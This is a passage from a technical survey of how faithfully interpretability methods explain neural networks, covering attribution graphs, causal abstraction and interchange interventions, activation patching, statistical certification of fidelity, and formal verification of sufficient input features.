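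The local model reproduces the original model's output on its prompt, but this is not evidence for the explanation, because the corrections guarantee it. The share of influence that passes through error nodes is more informative, since a graph in which they carry most of it may have missed the main steps. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph can show what information moved from one word to another but not why the network attended to the word it came from.

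A graph can also be wrong when its error nodes are small. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this with a small network for logical operations whose true steps are known. Suppose a network works out B from A in one layer and C from B in the next. An accurate description needs two active features, one per step. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single feature that detects A and contributes to the outputs of both layers. This produces the same outputs with fewer active features, so the sparsity penalty favours it. The graph then shows A leading straight to C, so the transcoder can be behaviourally faithful while getting the steps wrong. The paper also gives preliminary evidence from real language models, where single-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes implied very different explanations of the same behaviour.

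### How laboratories judge these tools

The laboratories that did most to promote sparse autoencoders have become more cautious about them. Anthropic appears to have moved to transcoders and similar tools in March 2025, according to Potts, a co-author of *AxBench* who works on competing methods. The same year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results and gave work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Chanin notes that these results included a safety-relevant probing task. According to Potts, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in a December 2025 post that the original plan of fully reverse-engineering language models had not made enough progress towards its near-term goals. They called for "pragmatic" work aimed at smaller, practically useful results.

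Potts thinks the field adopted sparse autoencoders without enough evidence and then turned away from them too abruptly. Understanding a large model completely might take 40 years, or 400, so we can conclude little from four years without success. If the purpose is safety, though, Potts agrees that smaller and more immediate goals make sense.

The laboratories still work with feature dictionaries. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode jointly replicated and extended the attribution graphs, and published the results on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features. A public library, *circuit-tracer*, now builds such graphs for models that have transcoders. It also lets users set a feature to any value and rerun the model to check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

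## Testing an explanation by intervening inside the network

Any explanation that lists the steps of a computation implies what should happen when someone alters an intermediate result, so researchers can test it by making that change, as *circuit-tracer* lets them do for attribution graphs. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise by defining when a simple step-by-step model correctly describes a network. Many attempts to measure faithfulness by experiment use this theory.

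### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction treats both the network and the simple model as lists of variables, each with a rule for computing it from earlier ones. An intervention overrides a rule and fixes the variable at a chosen value. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, relate the two with a pair of maps. The map τ translates a state of the network into values for the simple model's variables, and ω translates an intervention on the network into an intervention on the simple model. The simple model is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

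τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H with ω(i))

L is the network, H is the simple model, and Run gives the values of all the variables at the end of the computation. Intervening and then translating (the left side) must give the same result as translating and then intervening (the right side).

Suppose a network adds three numbers a, b and c, and someone explains it as "It adds the first two, then adds the third." The simple model has one intermediate variable, S:

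S = a + b

Y = S + c

The network has two internal units:

u = 2a + 2b + c

v = a + b − 2c

output = (3u − v)/5

Neither unit holds S alone, but both S and c can be computed from the two together, with S = (2u + v)/5 and c = (u − 2v)/5. These formulas are the map τ. For 1 + 2 + 3, u is 9 and v is −3, so S is 3 and the output is 6. For 4 + 5 + 6, u is 24 and v is −3, so S is 9 and the output is 15.

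Suppose we now copy S from the second sum into the first. In the simple model, S becomes 9, c stays at 3 and Y is 12. In the network, the state with S = 9 and c = 3 is u = 21 and v = 3, and the output is (63 − 3)/5 = 12, as the explanation predicts. Copying whole units would not have given 12, because copying u alone, or both units, gives 15, and copying v alone leaves the output at 6.

A single successful intervention is weak evidence for an explanation, because other explanations can predict the same output. If a value is copied from a network's run on 4 + 5 + 6 into its run on 1 + 2 + 3, the output is 12 whether that value represents a + b (9 + 3), b + c (1 + 11) or a + c (2 + 10). Copying from 4 + 6 + 9 distinguishes the three explanations, which predict 13, 16 and 15 respectively.

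Some definitions also require each variable of the simple model to have a set of units that no other variable shares. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that this matters because two models can agree under every matching intervention even when it is unclear where in the network each variable is. The adding network fails this requirement with u and v as its coordinates, but meets it with (2u + v)/5 and (u − 2v)/5.

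### Interchange interventions

An interchange intervention copies an internal value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after this copying matches the simple model's prediction. IIA has to be compared with chance, which is about 0.5 for a balanced yes-or-no task.

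Nobody knows the formula for S in a real network, so researchers search for it. The usual method is distributed alignment search (DAS):

1. Choose a layer, and decide how many dimensions the variable may occupy.
2. Rotate the layer's activations into new coordinates.
3. Run the network on a base and a source, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotate back and finish the run.
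4. Adjust the rotation so that the simple model's answer becomes more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many repetitions, measure IIA on pairs that the search did not use.

In the adding network, the search should find the direction that combines u and v in the ratio 2 to 1. Geiger and colleagues describe a real network that had learned to determine whether two pairs of objects show the same relation ("same" or "different"). The obvious algorithm classifies each pair and then compares the results. It matched no grouping of individual units, but it did match after a rotation of the layer. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses the same search to study how the language model Llama does addition when it reasons about cyclic concepts.

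A rotation can also find a variable that the network doesn't use. Suppose a different adding network has u = a + b + c and v = a + b − c, and outputs u. Half the sum of the two units is again S, and swapping it changes the output for 1 + 2 + 3 from 6 to 12. Every swap succeeds, so the IIA is 1. But the network adds all three numbers in a single step, and its output never depends on v. The swap works because it computes S from both units, including the unused v, and writes the result into u, which determines the output.

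*Parasite Features* (2026) gives conditions under which linear maps can find features of this sort, which imitate the hypothesised variable by linking causally unrelated parts of the network, and shows that some linear maps do find them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) recounts a dispute that predates the name. Makelov and colleagues called such results "interpretability illusions", and Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may be artefacts of particular tests and depend on the definition of causality. The second adding network satisfies the definition of causal abstraction exactly. The explanation gives a way to control the output through S, but it is misleading about the steps the network ordinarily takes.

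### Activation patching and circuits

Researchers often have no complete simple model to test and only want to know which components matter for a behaviour. Activation patching answers this with a pair of prompts. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". A corrupted version might have Mary giving the drink. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt, copies the activations of some components from the clean run, and sees how far the original answer comes back. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the usual score as

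recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted)/(g_clean − g_corrupted)

where g is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". If g is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted one and 2.5 after patching, recovery is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Asiaee counts values below 0 as 0 and values above 1 as 1, which keeps the average within fixed limits but hides any patch that overshoots.

A set of components found this way is called a circuit. The best-known circuit is the one for this task in GPT-2 Small, an old OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. Asiaee measured circuits of 3 to 13 heads, and all had an average recovery between 0.959 and 0.972. The smallest had an average recovery of 0.964 and contains only the "name mover" heads, which copy the name to the output.

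High recovery shows that the information passes through these three heads, but not that they do the whole task. Their activations in the clean run already contain the results of earlier components, such as whichever ones detect the repeated name. Copying the entire last layer would give a recovery of 1 on any task and explain nothing. Finding where the information came from requires other experiments, such as path patching, which copies values along one connection at a time. To test whether a component is necessary, rather than sufficient, researchers remove it from a clean run. They then have to choose what to replace it with, as they do when removing input features.

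Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2022, tests a hypothesis by making changes that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true. For example, if part of a network that computes a + b + c holds only a + b, then replacing that part's value in a run on 1 + 2 + 3 with its value from a run on 0 + 3 + 8 should leave the output at 6, because 1 + 2 and 0 + 3 both equal 3. The tester makes many such replacements throughout the network and measures how much of the network's performance remains. A hypothesis can pass trivially if it is so detailed that only identical inputs count as interchangeable, because then no replacement changes anything.

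### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the map to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction the definition rules out almost nothing. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
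- Every layer retains enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
- From every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The abstraction has to hold for all interventions that copy values from real inputs, including copies made after earlier copies.

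An odd algorithm for addition shows how the proof works. Suppose someone claims that a network calculates a + b + c by first computing D = a − b and then adding 2b + c, which always gives the right total. If a layer retains enough information to identify the input, a sufficiently complicated map can convert the state for 1 + 2 + 3 into D = −1 in one coordinate and a code for the whole input in another. Copying D from 7 + 5 + 6 changes the first coordinate to 2, and the algorithm now predicts 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. No real input produces D = 2 together with the code for 1 + 2 + 3, so the map can send this combination to any internal state, including one from which the network outputs 9. The same method works for any algorithm, with all of the algorithm's steps carried out in the map.

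Sutter and colleagues consider the assumptions reasonable. They prove that, ignoring rounding, the second holds almost surely for untrained transformers, and they accept that the third can fail in theory. But a proof that a map exists doesn't show that anyone could find it, so they also tried to learn such maps, using reversible neural networks in place of rotations.

The first experiment used a small network trained on the relation task, which is to decide whether two pairs of numbers are of the same kind, either both made up of equal numbers or both made up of unequal ones. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the obvious algorithm fell sharply in the third layer when rotations were used, which would normally suggest that the network no longer stores the intermediate results, whether each pair is equal, in a usable form there. The non-linear maps gave nearly perfect IIA in every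 layer, but the most complex of them also reached over 80% on an untrained copy of the network.

Sutter and colleagues also tested a simple algorithm for the "Mary and John" task on Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. The algorithm works out which of two orders the names appear in, then chooses the matching name. Only the two larger models ever learned the task, yet the non-linear maps reached 100% IIA on untrained models of every size. The untrained models can't do the task, and they give the right answers only while the map is intervening. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that performs the task.

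For the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect scores at every stage of training, even though the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. Linear maps' scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task. That is some reason to trust linear maps more, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formalize this intuition, and the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did.

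### Restricting the map or demanding generalisation

One reply is to allow only linear maps. Later layers can easily read out linearly stored information, so a linear map is less likely to be doing the computation itself. According to Geiger and colleagues, nobody had yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do store symbols non-linearly, and a linear search would miss them. Even a linear map can find a variable that plays no part in the ordinary computation, as a rotation does in the second adding network.

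Geiger and colleagues instead accept the theorem as a result about implementation but deny that every true claim of implementation explains something. A good explanation should predict what the system will do in cases nobody has examined. They grant that the network implements every such algorithm in a minimal sense, because the map would give control over the network's output. Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar problem decades ago, when they argued that loose definitions of computation make almost any physical system implement almost any program.

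They imagine a child who can tell whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If the child does this by judging each pair and comparing the results, the skill should carry over to arrows pointing up or down. An explanation tied to a list of shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. The experiments by Sutter and colleagues give this reply some support. Their learned map for the "Mary and John" task failed when the names used in testing were different from those used in training. With familiar names, the maps worked on unseen sentences, including for untrained models. An ordinary held-out test is therefore too easy, and the new inputs have to differ in a way that a memorised map couldn't handle.

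A less demanding safeguard is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network and report both scores. If the copy scores 0.8, a score of 0.85 for the trained network is weak evidence of what that network learned. Another option is to penalize complex explanations. Gauderis and colleagues propose setting a minimum level of faithfulness and choosing the simplest explanation that reaches it. Their measure concerns the explanation itself, but if the map counted as part of the explanation, a map that worked like a lookup table would be penalized more than a rotation.

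In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two networks work the same way without naming the algorithm either one uses. They alter parts of each network that don't affect its behaviour, producing variants that should share its algorithm. They then check whether one network's activations resemble those of its own variants more than those of the other network's variants. The score is close to 1 if the activations resemble both sets equally.

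One test of the method used hand-built networks that implement six known algorithms for detecting whether a list is a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Networks with the same algorithm had high similarity scores. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. On the "Mary and John" task, the averages were 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two, which fits earlier findings that the families use different circuits. The method measures similarity with linear maps, so it also depends on the assumption that linear structure is what matters.

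### Sorting inputs by how well an explanation fits

An IIA of 0.78 could mean that an explanation is slightly wrong everywhere or that it is right on most inputs and useless on the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find out:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate location for the variable, with DAS or simple patching.
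3. Draw a graph in which each input is a point, and connect two inputs if swaps between them work in both directions. Then look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
4. Train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to that group.

They first trained GPT-2 Small to evaluate the formula (A and B) or C, where A, B and C are each true half the time. They then searched for where the model represented the final answer and found an early location with an IIA of about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into one group where "A and B" was always false, so the answer was just C, and another where "A and B" was always true.

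This pattern suggests that the location stores only C. If it does, copying C gives the predicted answer whenever C is true in the source, which happens half the time. When C is false, the prediction holds only if "A and B" has the same value in both inputs, which has a probability of 0.625. The expected score is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625, or about 0.81, close to the score Li and colleagues found. They then searched for "A and B" as a separate variable, found it, and repeated the procedure to split it into A and B. The result also distinguished the network's method from (A or C) and (B or C), which gives the same answers by different steps.

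The second test used the language model Gemma-2-2B-Instruct. A prompt listed ten facts of the form "John fills a cup with beer", and the model had to say who filled a particular container. The proposed explanation was that the model looks up the fact by its position in the list. Only 24% of pairs were connected. The well-explained group consisted mostly of questions about the first three facts and the last one. A classifier that used only the position picked out new inputs on which 90% of swaps worked, and one that used sparse autoencoder features raised this to 98%. The explanation is therefore good for facts near the ends of the list but poor as a general account.

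High accuracy within a group is good evidence only if the variable takes different values within that group. In a third test, Li and colleagues looked for the language of a city's country in Llama-3.1-8B and got an IIA of only 14.3%. The graph contained one group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. But swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should change nothing, so a location unconnected to language would also pass. Li and colleagues conclude that the location does not represent language in general. The group in which "A and B" is always true has the same weakness, because the answer never varies within it.

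It would also be circular to choose the inputs on which an explanation works and then report a high score for them. The classifier guards against this by turning the group into a rule that can fail on new inputs. The first step discards the network's mistakes, so it leaves out the cases that a user may most want explained.

### Confidence that survives repeated checking

IIA and recovery are averages over a sample of swaps, and researchers often report them without saying how far off they might be. Asiaee's method, Certified Interventional Fidelity, treats every such score as an estimate of a true average over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. For scores between 0 and 1, a standard result limits the error after n runs. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within

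√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true average. At 95% confidence (δ = 0.05) and 5,000 runs, the margin is 0.019.

This margin is valid only if the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, people look at the score after 100 runs, look again after 500, and stop when it seems good enough. Each look gives a lucky sample another chance to pass, so the probability of a false claim rises above 5%. A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval after every run, with a 95% probability that all the intervals contain the true score, so the researcher can stop at any point.

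The simplest construction divides the 5% allowance for error among all possible stopping points. The first run gets about 3%, the second a quarter of that, the third a ninth, and so on, and these shares add up to 5%. This makes the interval wider, with a margin of 0.046 after 5,000 runs.

A second construction is much more efficient when the scores vary little. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that the network and its explanation disagree on 10% of swaps. If the claim is true, the bets are fair, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. Reaching 20 is therefore enough evidence to reject the claim. The method repeats this for every possible disagreement rate and keeps the rates it has not rejected.

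Asiaee tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 98% accuracy. The explanations were compressed copies of the network that kept 64, 128 or 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test used two images. Each retained unit's value for the first image was replaced, with probability p, by its value for the second. The test then checked whether the original and compressed networks named the same digit. Fidelity is the share of tests on which they agreed. The table gives the results with 256 units.

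| How the copy was compressed | Fidelity at p = 0.5 | Fidelity at p = 0.1 | Runs to certify 0.90 at p = 0.1, by betting | The same, by the simple method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 | 1,141 |
| Merge units using fitted formulas | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 | 1,219 |
| Keep units at random | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 | 3,549 |

At p = 0.5, no compressed network of any size reached 0.90, and the best scored 0.689. A fourth method, which set the removed units to zero, scored about 0.10, roughly the same as guessing among ten digits.

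The 64 runs are enough to certify that fidelity is at least 0.90, but not that it is 0.990. Certifying 0.95 for the same network took 252 runs. Sixty-four is close to the minimum, because the method's bets can increase the stake by at most 5% per run, so the stake needs at least 62 runs to reach 20. An uncompressed copy, which can never disagree with the original, also needed 64 runs.

To check the guarantee, Asiaee simulated a researcher who looked at the results after every 10 runs and stopped as soon as the interval excluded a chosen value. The 95% betting intervals contained the true value in 96.6% of 500 repetitions. Someone who tests many circuits and reports the best needs a separate correction, because the best result is partly due to luck. The simplest correction divides the allowed 5% error rate by the number of circuits tested.

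Researchers can also sample more heavily from swaps that seem likely to fail, provided they weight each result to correct for the uneven sampling, so that the average still refers to the original distribution. In Asiaee's comparisons, though, plain random sampling had the lowest median number of runs, both for certifying a good explanation and for rejecting a poor one.

### The interventions are part of the claim

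The same compressed network has a fidelity of 0.689 or 0.990, depending on p. At p = 0.1, a swap replaces about 26 of the 256 units, and most of the original image's information survives. At p = 0.5, it replaces about 128, and the layer holds a mixture of two images that no real image would produce. At p = 0, the test would only compare answers on ordinary images, which measures behavioural faithfulness.

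Neither setting suits every purpose. Someone who wants to predict the effect of small edits can rely on the result at 0.1. That result gives little support to the claim that the compressed network computes its answers the same way as the original, because a mild swap often leaves both networks' answers unchanged. A low score at 0.5 is some evidence against that claim, but the score may be low partly because of how the original network behaves in conditions that never arise in normal use. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention strengths.

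How disagreement is scored matters more as the swaps get stronger. Up to p = 0.2, comparing the chosen digits and comparing the full probabilities gave statistically indistinguishable results. At p = 0.5, fidelity was 0.674 when comparing digits and 0.578 under one version of the probability comparison, and the intervals did not overlap.

Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate, not the choice of what to estimate. The method would certify a non-linear map that scores 100% on an untrained language model as quickly as it would certify a correct explanation. The certified fidelity is also an average, so an explanation that scores 0.99 can still fail completely on a rare kind of input.

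Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, aim to guarantee that an explanation agrees with the network under every intervention up to a chosen size. Their method starts with candidate explanations that all fit the observed data. It repeatedly picks an intervention on which the remaining candidates disagree, tries it on the network, and discards the candidates that predicted the wrong result. It stops when no intervention within the size limit would separate the remaining candidates. If the original set included a correct explanation, every remaining candidate must agree with the network on all interventions within that limit, including untested ones.

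They applied the method to networks that read images of three coloured digits, in which the ink colour tracked the size of the digit. Networks that relied on shape could not be distinguished from networks that relied on colour on the images they had seen. The method certified each network with an average of 13.6 edits per image. The certificates held whenever the network's true explanation was among the candidates. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, certificates about that unit could be false without any warning. Twenty further random interventions exposed 69% of these false certificates.

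## Proving that chosen features fix the output

Unlike the certificates of Khanzadeh and colleagues, some guarantees need no list of candidate explanations. For example, a computer can sometimes prove that certain input features fix the network's decision whatever values the other features take within a stated range, even when that range contains infinitely many inputs.

### Abductive explanations

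A set of features with this property is an abductive explanation. Let x be the input, S the set of features and B the range of allowed inputs. Then S is an abductive explanation of the decision f(x) if

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in B that agrees with x on all the features in S

This is stricter than the sufficiency test described earlier, because one exception anywhere in the range refutes the claim.

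Holding every input feature at its value always fixes the output, so researchers look for a minimal set, one that no longer fixes the output if any feature is removed. Suppose the example network's input is (1, 1), both features can range from 0 to 1, and the decision is an output of exactly 1. With x1 held at 1, the total is at least 1 for any x2, so {x1} is an abductive explanation. By the same argument, so is {x2}. The empty set is not, because the output at (0, 0) is 0. Both {x1} and {x2} are therefore minimal, and proving that one of them fixes the output gives no reason to prefer it to the other.

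Minimal sets can also differ in size. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three features in which {x2, x3} is minimal even though x1 alone also fixes the output. The smallest possible set is called a minimum explanation and is usually much harder to find than a minimal one.

A set of features is "contrastive" if changing them can change the decision. At (1, 1), changing either input alone cannot do so but changing both can, so {x1, x2} is the only minimal contrastive set. *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2023) uses the known result that the minimal abductive explanations are exactly the minimal sets that contain at least one feature from every contrastive set. Here those are {x1} and {x2}, so holding either input at 1 is provably enough to fix the output.

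An explanation depends on how far the free features can vary as well as on which features are fixed. Early work let the free features take any value. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a later move to small regions around the input as necessary for meaningful explanations of models as complex as neural networks. If each input at (1, 1) can fall by at most 0.2, the total stays above 1 and the empty set becomes an abductive explanation. That proof is correct, but it does not mean that the network ignores its inputs.

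### How a verifier checks a set

A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the range that keeps the chosen features at their original values but changes the decision. If the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, the set of chosen features is an abductive explanation.

The simplest verifiers pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers. To check {x1} at (1, 1), a verifier sets x1 to 1 and lets x2 range from 0 to 1. The sum inside the hidden unit, 1 − x1 − x2, then lies between −1 and 0, so h is 0 and the output is 1 for all of the infinitely many possible values of x2.

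Ranges can be too wide to settle the question. A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but for x between 0 and 1 this method gives a range from −1 to 1, because it treats the two terms as if they could vary independently. Better verifiers use linear bounds that track such dependencies. If the bounds are still too wide, the verifier can split the problem, for example by whether a unit's input is positive or negative, and bound each case separately. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) credits this combination, known as branch and bound, with making exact verification possible at scale. But each split can double the number of cases, and the problem is NP-hard.

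Most methods find a minimal set with a greedy loop:

1. Start with all the features fixed.
2. Pick a feature and ask the verifier whether the others are still enough without it.
3. If they are, free that feature for good. Otherwise keep it fixed.
4. Repeat until every feature has had its turn.

One pass is enough, because fixing extra features cannot break the guarantee. If the loop could not free a feature while many others were fixed, it could not free that feature later with fewer fixed. The order in which the loop tries features still affects the result. At (1, 1), trying to free x1 first gives {x2}, and trying to free x2 first gives {x1}.

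### Proving the claim on a smaller network

An image with 784 pixels needs 784 queries, each of which may be slow. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, save time by running most of the queries on a smaller network. They merge hidden units that behave similarly and track the range of values the merged units could have had, so the smaller network outputs a range of scores for each class instead of a single score. The chosen pixels are proven to fix the output if the lowest possible score of the winning class is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class.

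Their toy network has three inputs and three hidden units, and it outputs class 2 for the input (0, 1, 1). With inputs 2 and 3 fixed and input 1 free between 0 and 1, the first two hidden units lie between 3 and 5, and the third lies between 6 and 7. Merging all three gives one unit between 3 and 7. Class 1's weights on the hidden units total 4, so its score lies between 12 and 28. Class 2's weights total 7 and it adds 10, so its score lies between 31 and 59, which is higher than class 1's for any value of input 1 in that range.

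| Fixed inputs | Network | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Proof succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | Original | 15 to 22 | 46 to 55 | Yes |
| 2 and 3 | All three units merged | 12 to 28 | 31 to 59 | Yes |
| 3 only | All three units merged | 4 to 28 | 17 to 59 | No |
| 3 only | First two units merged | 8 to 22 | 37 to 55 | Yes |

A successful proof carries over to the original network because the small network's ranges always contain the original's values. The argument goes layer by layer. If the ranges at one layer contain the true activations, then the ranges computed from them contain the true activations at the next layer, and merging only widens ranges. The original scores must therefore lie within the final ranges, and if those ranges put class 2 ahead, so does the original network. (The toy example merges units in a way that is safe only with positive weights. The real method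 deletes the merged units and adds the range of their combined effect to the next layer.)

A failed proof on the merged network does not show that the fixed features are insufficient in the original network. In the third row, input 3 alone is enough in the original network, but the ranges are too wide to prove it. When a proof fails, the method runs the original network on the apparent counterexample. If the decision changes, the feature has to stay fixed. Otherwise the method splits some of the merged units and tries again, starting at 10% of the original units and adding 10% at a time. In the worst case it ends up with the original network. Even then, the final set is certain to be minimal only if the verifier can settle every query. If the verifier's bounds are loose, the method may keep a feature that the decision doesn't need.

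Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB). Free pixels could change by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or by only 0.001 for the photographs, because that network was fragile. The last columns give the average size of the explanation when the search was stopped after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 seconds.

| Images | Weights in the network | Average time, original | Average time, merged | Pixels fixed, original | Pixels fixed, merged |
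|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.4 million | 208 s | 122 s | 409 of 784 | 204 |
| Photographs | 4.2 million | 1,838 s | 1,181 s | 449 of 1,024 | 308 |
| Traffic signs | 0.6 million | 23,504 s | 10,235 s | 502 of 1,024 | 231 |

Merging saves a lot of time, but explaining one traffic sign still took nearly three hours. On a text classifier with few non-linear units, merging barely helped (0.66 seconds instead of 0.71). The order of the pixels also affected the size of the explanations. On the digits, explanations averaged 153 pixels when the method started with the pixels that affected the output least, and 231 when it went through the image in order.

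They also checked two methods that choose sufficient features by sampling. The sets from Anchors were sufficient for 25% of the digits, 3% of the photographs and 17% of the signs, and those from SIS for 22%, 0% and 6%. Sampling can only show that exceptions are rare, so this is a harder test than the methods were built for. But the chosen features usually did not guarantee the output, even against changes too small to see.

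### Freeing many features at once

The greedy loop tests one feature at a time because proving that two features can each vary safely doesn't justify freeing both. At (1, 1), for example, either x1 or x2 can safely vary alone, but not both together.

FAME avoids this by using a budget. For each rival class, a verifier computes a linear upper bound on how far that class's score could exceed the winning class's score. The bound starts below zero at the original input, and each free feature can raise it by at most a known amount. If the total stays at or below zero for every rival, all the free features can vary at once. Suppose the bounds for two rivals start at −10 and −20, which gives budgets of 10 and 20, and three features could raise them by 2 and 8, 7 and 4, and 3 and 3. FAME frees the third feature first, because it uses the smallest share of either budget, and then the first. Together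 they use 5 and 11. Adding the second feature would bring the first rival's total to 12, which exceeds its budget of 10, so that feature stays fixed.

The bounds are tighter when fewer features can vary, so FAME begins by limiting how many can change at once. It frees a batch of features, recomputes the bounds and looks for more to free. Finally, it tests the remaining features individually.

Because the bounds are loose, the result may include unnecessary features. Boumazouza and colleagues measure how many there could be. They free each fixed feature separately, along with the features that are already free, and search for an input that changes the decision. If they find one, the feature must stay fixed. The remaining features are undecided, and a minimal set within the result could be smaller by at most their number. An exact method, VERIX+, can then determine which of them to keep.

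| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VERIX+ | Undecided features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 features, 13.9 s | 225, 8.8 s | 224, 13.7 s | 44 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160, 56.7 s | 122, 5.6 s | 114, 33.8 s | 104 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313, 56.2 s | 333, 5.3 s | 333, 9.3 s | 12 |
| Signs, convolutional | 338, 185.0 s | 322, 7.4 s | 322, 138.1 s | 220 |

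The upper limit on the number of unnecessary features can be a large overestimate. On the last network, up to 220 features might have been unnecessary, but VERIX+ removed none. On each of the other networks, it removed fewer than nine on average. FAME's sets are smaller than those from VERIX+ alone on three networks and larger on the fourth, which is possible because one decision can have minimal sets of different sizes.

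These networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten units each. On a deeper network with five convolutional layers, exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's repeated search freed an average of 476 of 1,024 pixels in about 32 minutes on a powerful graphics processor, whereas a single round freed fewer than six. For the full procedure, the paper reports a lower average of 241 free pixels over the whole dataset, so the explanation still includes 783 pixels on average, more than three-quarters of the image.

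### What the range leaves out

Two proofs of sufficiency can cover very different ranges, so Boumazouza and colleagues seem to oversimplify when they argue that size is the only thing left to compare once a verifier guarantees sufficiency. When Bassan, Elboher and colleagues let the free pixels of the digits change by 0.007, explanations averaged 59 pixels. The average rose to 219 when they allowed changes of 0.012, so the smaller explanations were guaranteed only for smaller changes.

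Narrow ranges also limit what we can conclude when an explanation leaves out a feature. The explanation for one traffic sign left out the red circle around its edge, but the free pixels could change by only 0.01, so the circle stayed red in every image the proof covered. The proof shows that small changes to the circle don't affect the output, not that the network would recognise the sign without it. With ranges this small, an abductive explanation tells us more about where small changes could alter the decision than about which features the network used.

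Widening the range adds unrealistic inputs. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal in the data. At (0.5, 0.5), fixing x1 would be enough in practice, since x2 would also be 0.5 and the output 1. But a proof over the whole square must cover x2 = 0, where the output is 0.5, so it has to fix both inputs. For images, nearly all combinations of pixel values look like noise, and covering them can make an explanation much larger than it would need to be for real pictures alone. An ideal range would contain all realistic inputs and nothing else, but nobody knows how to specify that range for photographs.

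Even with a perfect range, these proofs concern only outputs. Programs A and B compute the same outputs as the example network by different steps, so they have the same abductive explanations as the network.

### Agents that act over several steps

An explanation can identify which observations were enough to determine a whole sequence of an agent's actions. Bassan, Amir and colleagues define a k-step explanation as a set of features for each step that together guarantee the agent will repeat all k actions. The proof of this guarantee also uses a rule specifying which situations can follow a given situation.

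This rule can make explanations much shorter. Suppose an agent in a long corridor walks only when a light is on, and the light never changes. Fixing the light at the first step is enough to explain three steps, whereas explaining each step separately would mean fixing it three times.

Chaining k copies of the network together can prove such claims over k steps, but it makes each query k times larger. The incremental method needs only one copy per query. It shrinks the set for the first step while keeping everything later fixed, then moves to the second step, and so on. Another method finds the smallest explanation by working backwards from each step to find the contrastive sets, then picking the fewest features that include at least one from each set.

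They tested these methods on agents that walk across a grid with obstacles, using eight observations per step and up to 14 steps.

| Method | Goal | Average time | Average features fixed | Runs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All steps in one query | Minimal | 304 s | 33 | 98% |
| Each step separately | Minimal at each step | 1 s | 34 | 99.9% |
| Incremental | Minimal | 1 s | 18 | 99.7% |
| All steps in one query | Smallest | 405 s | 14 | 29.8% |
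| Incremental | Smallest | 1,396 s | 7 | 17.9% |
| Working backwards | Smallest | 39 s | 7 | 99.7% |

The averages include only runs that finished, so the two methods that mostly timed out probably look better than they should. In one case, five observations out of 64 were enough to fix an eight-step path. These were some of the agent's location readings at the start and a single sensor at the sixth step. A policy graph could not give this kind of guarantee about a particular run. But the proof depends on the rule for what can happen next, and for a robot in a real building, somebody has to write that rule correctly.

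### Circuits that provably match the network

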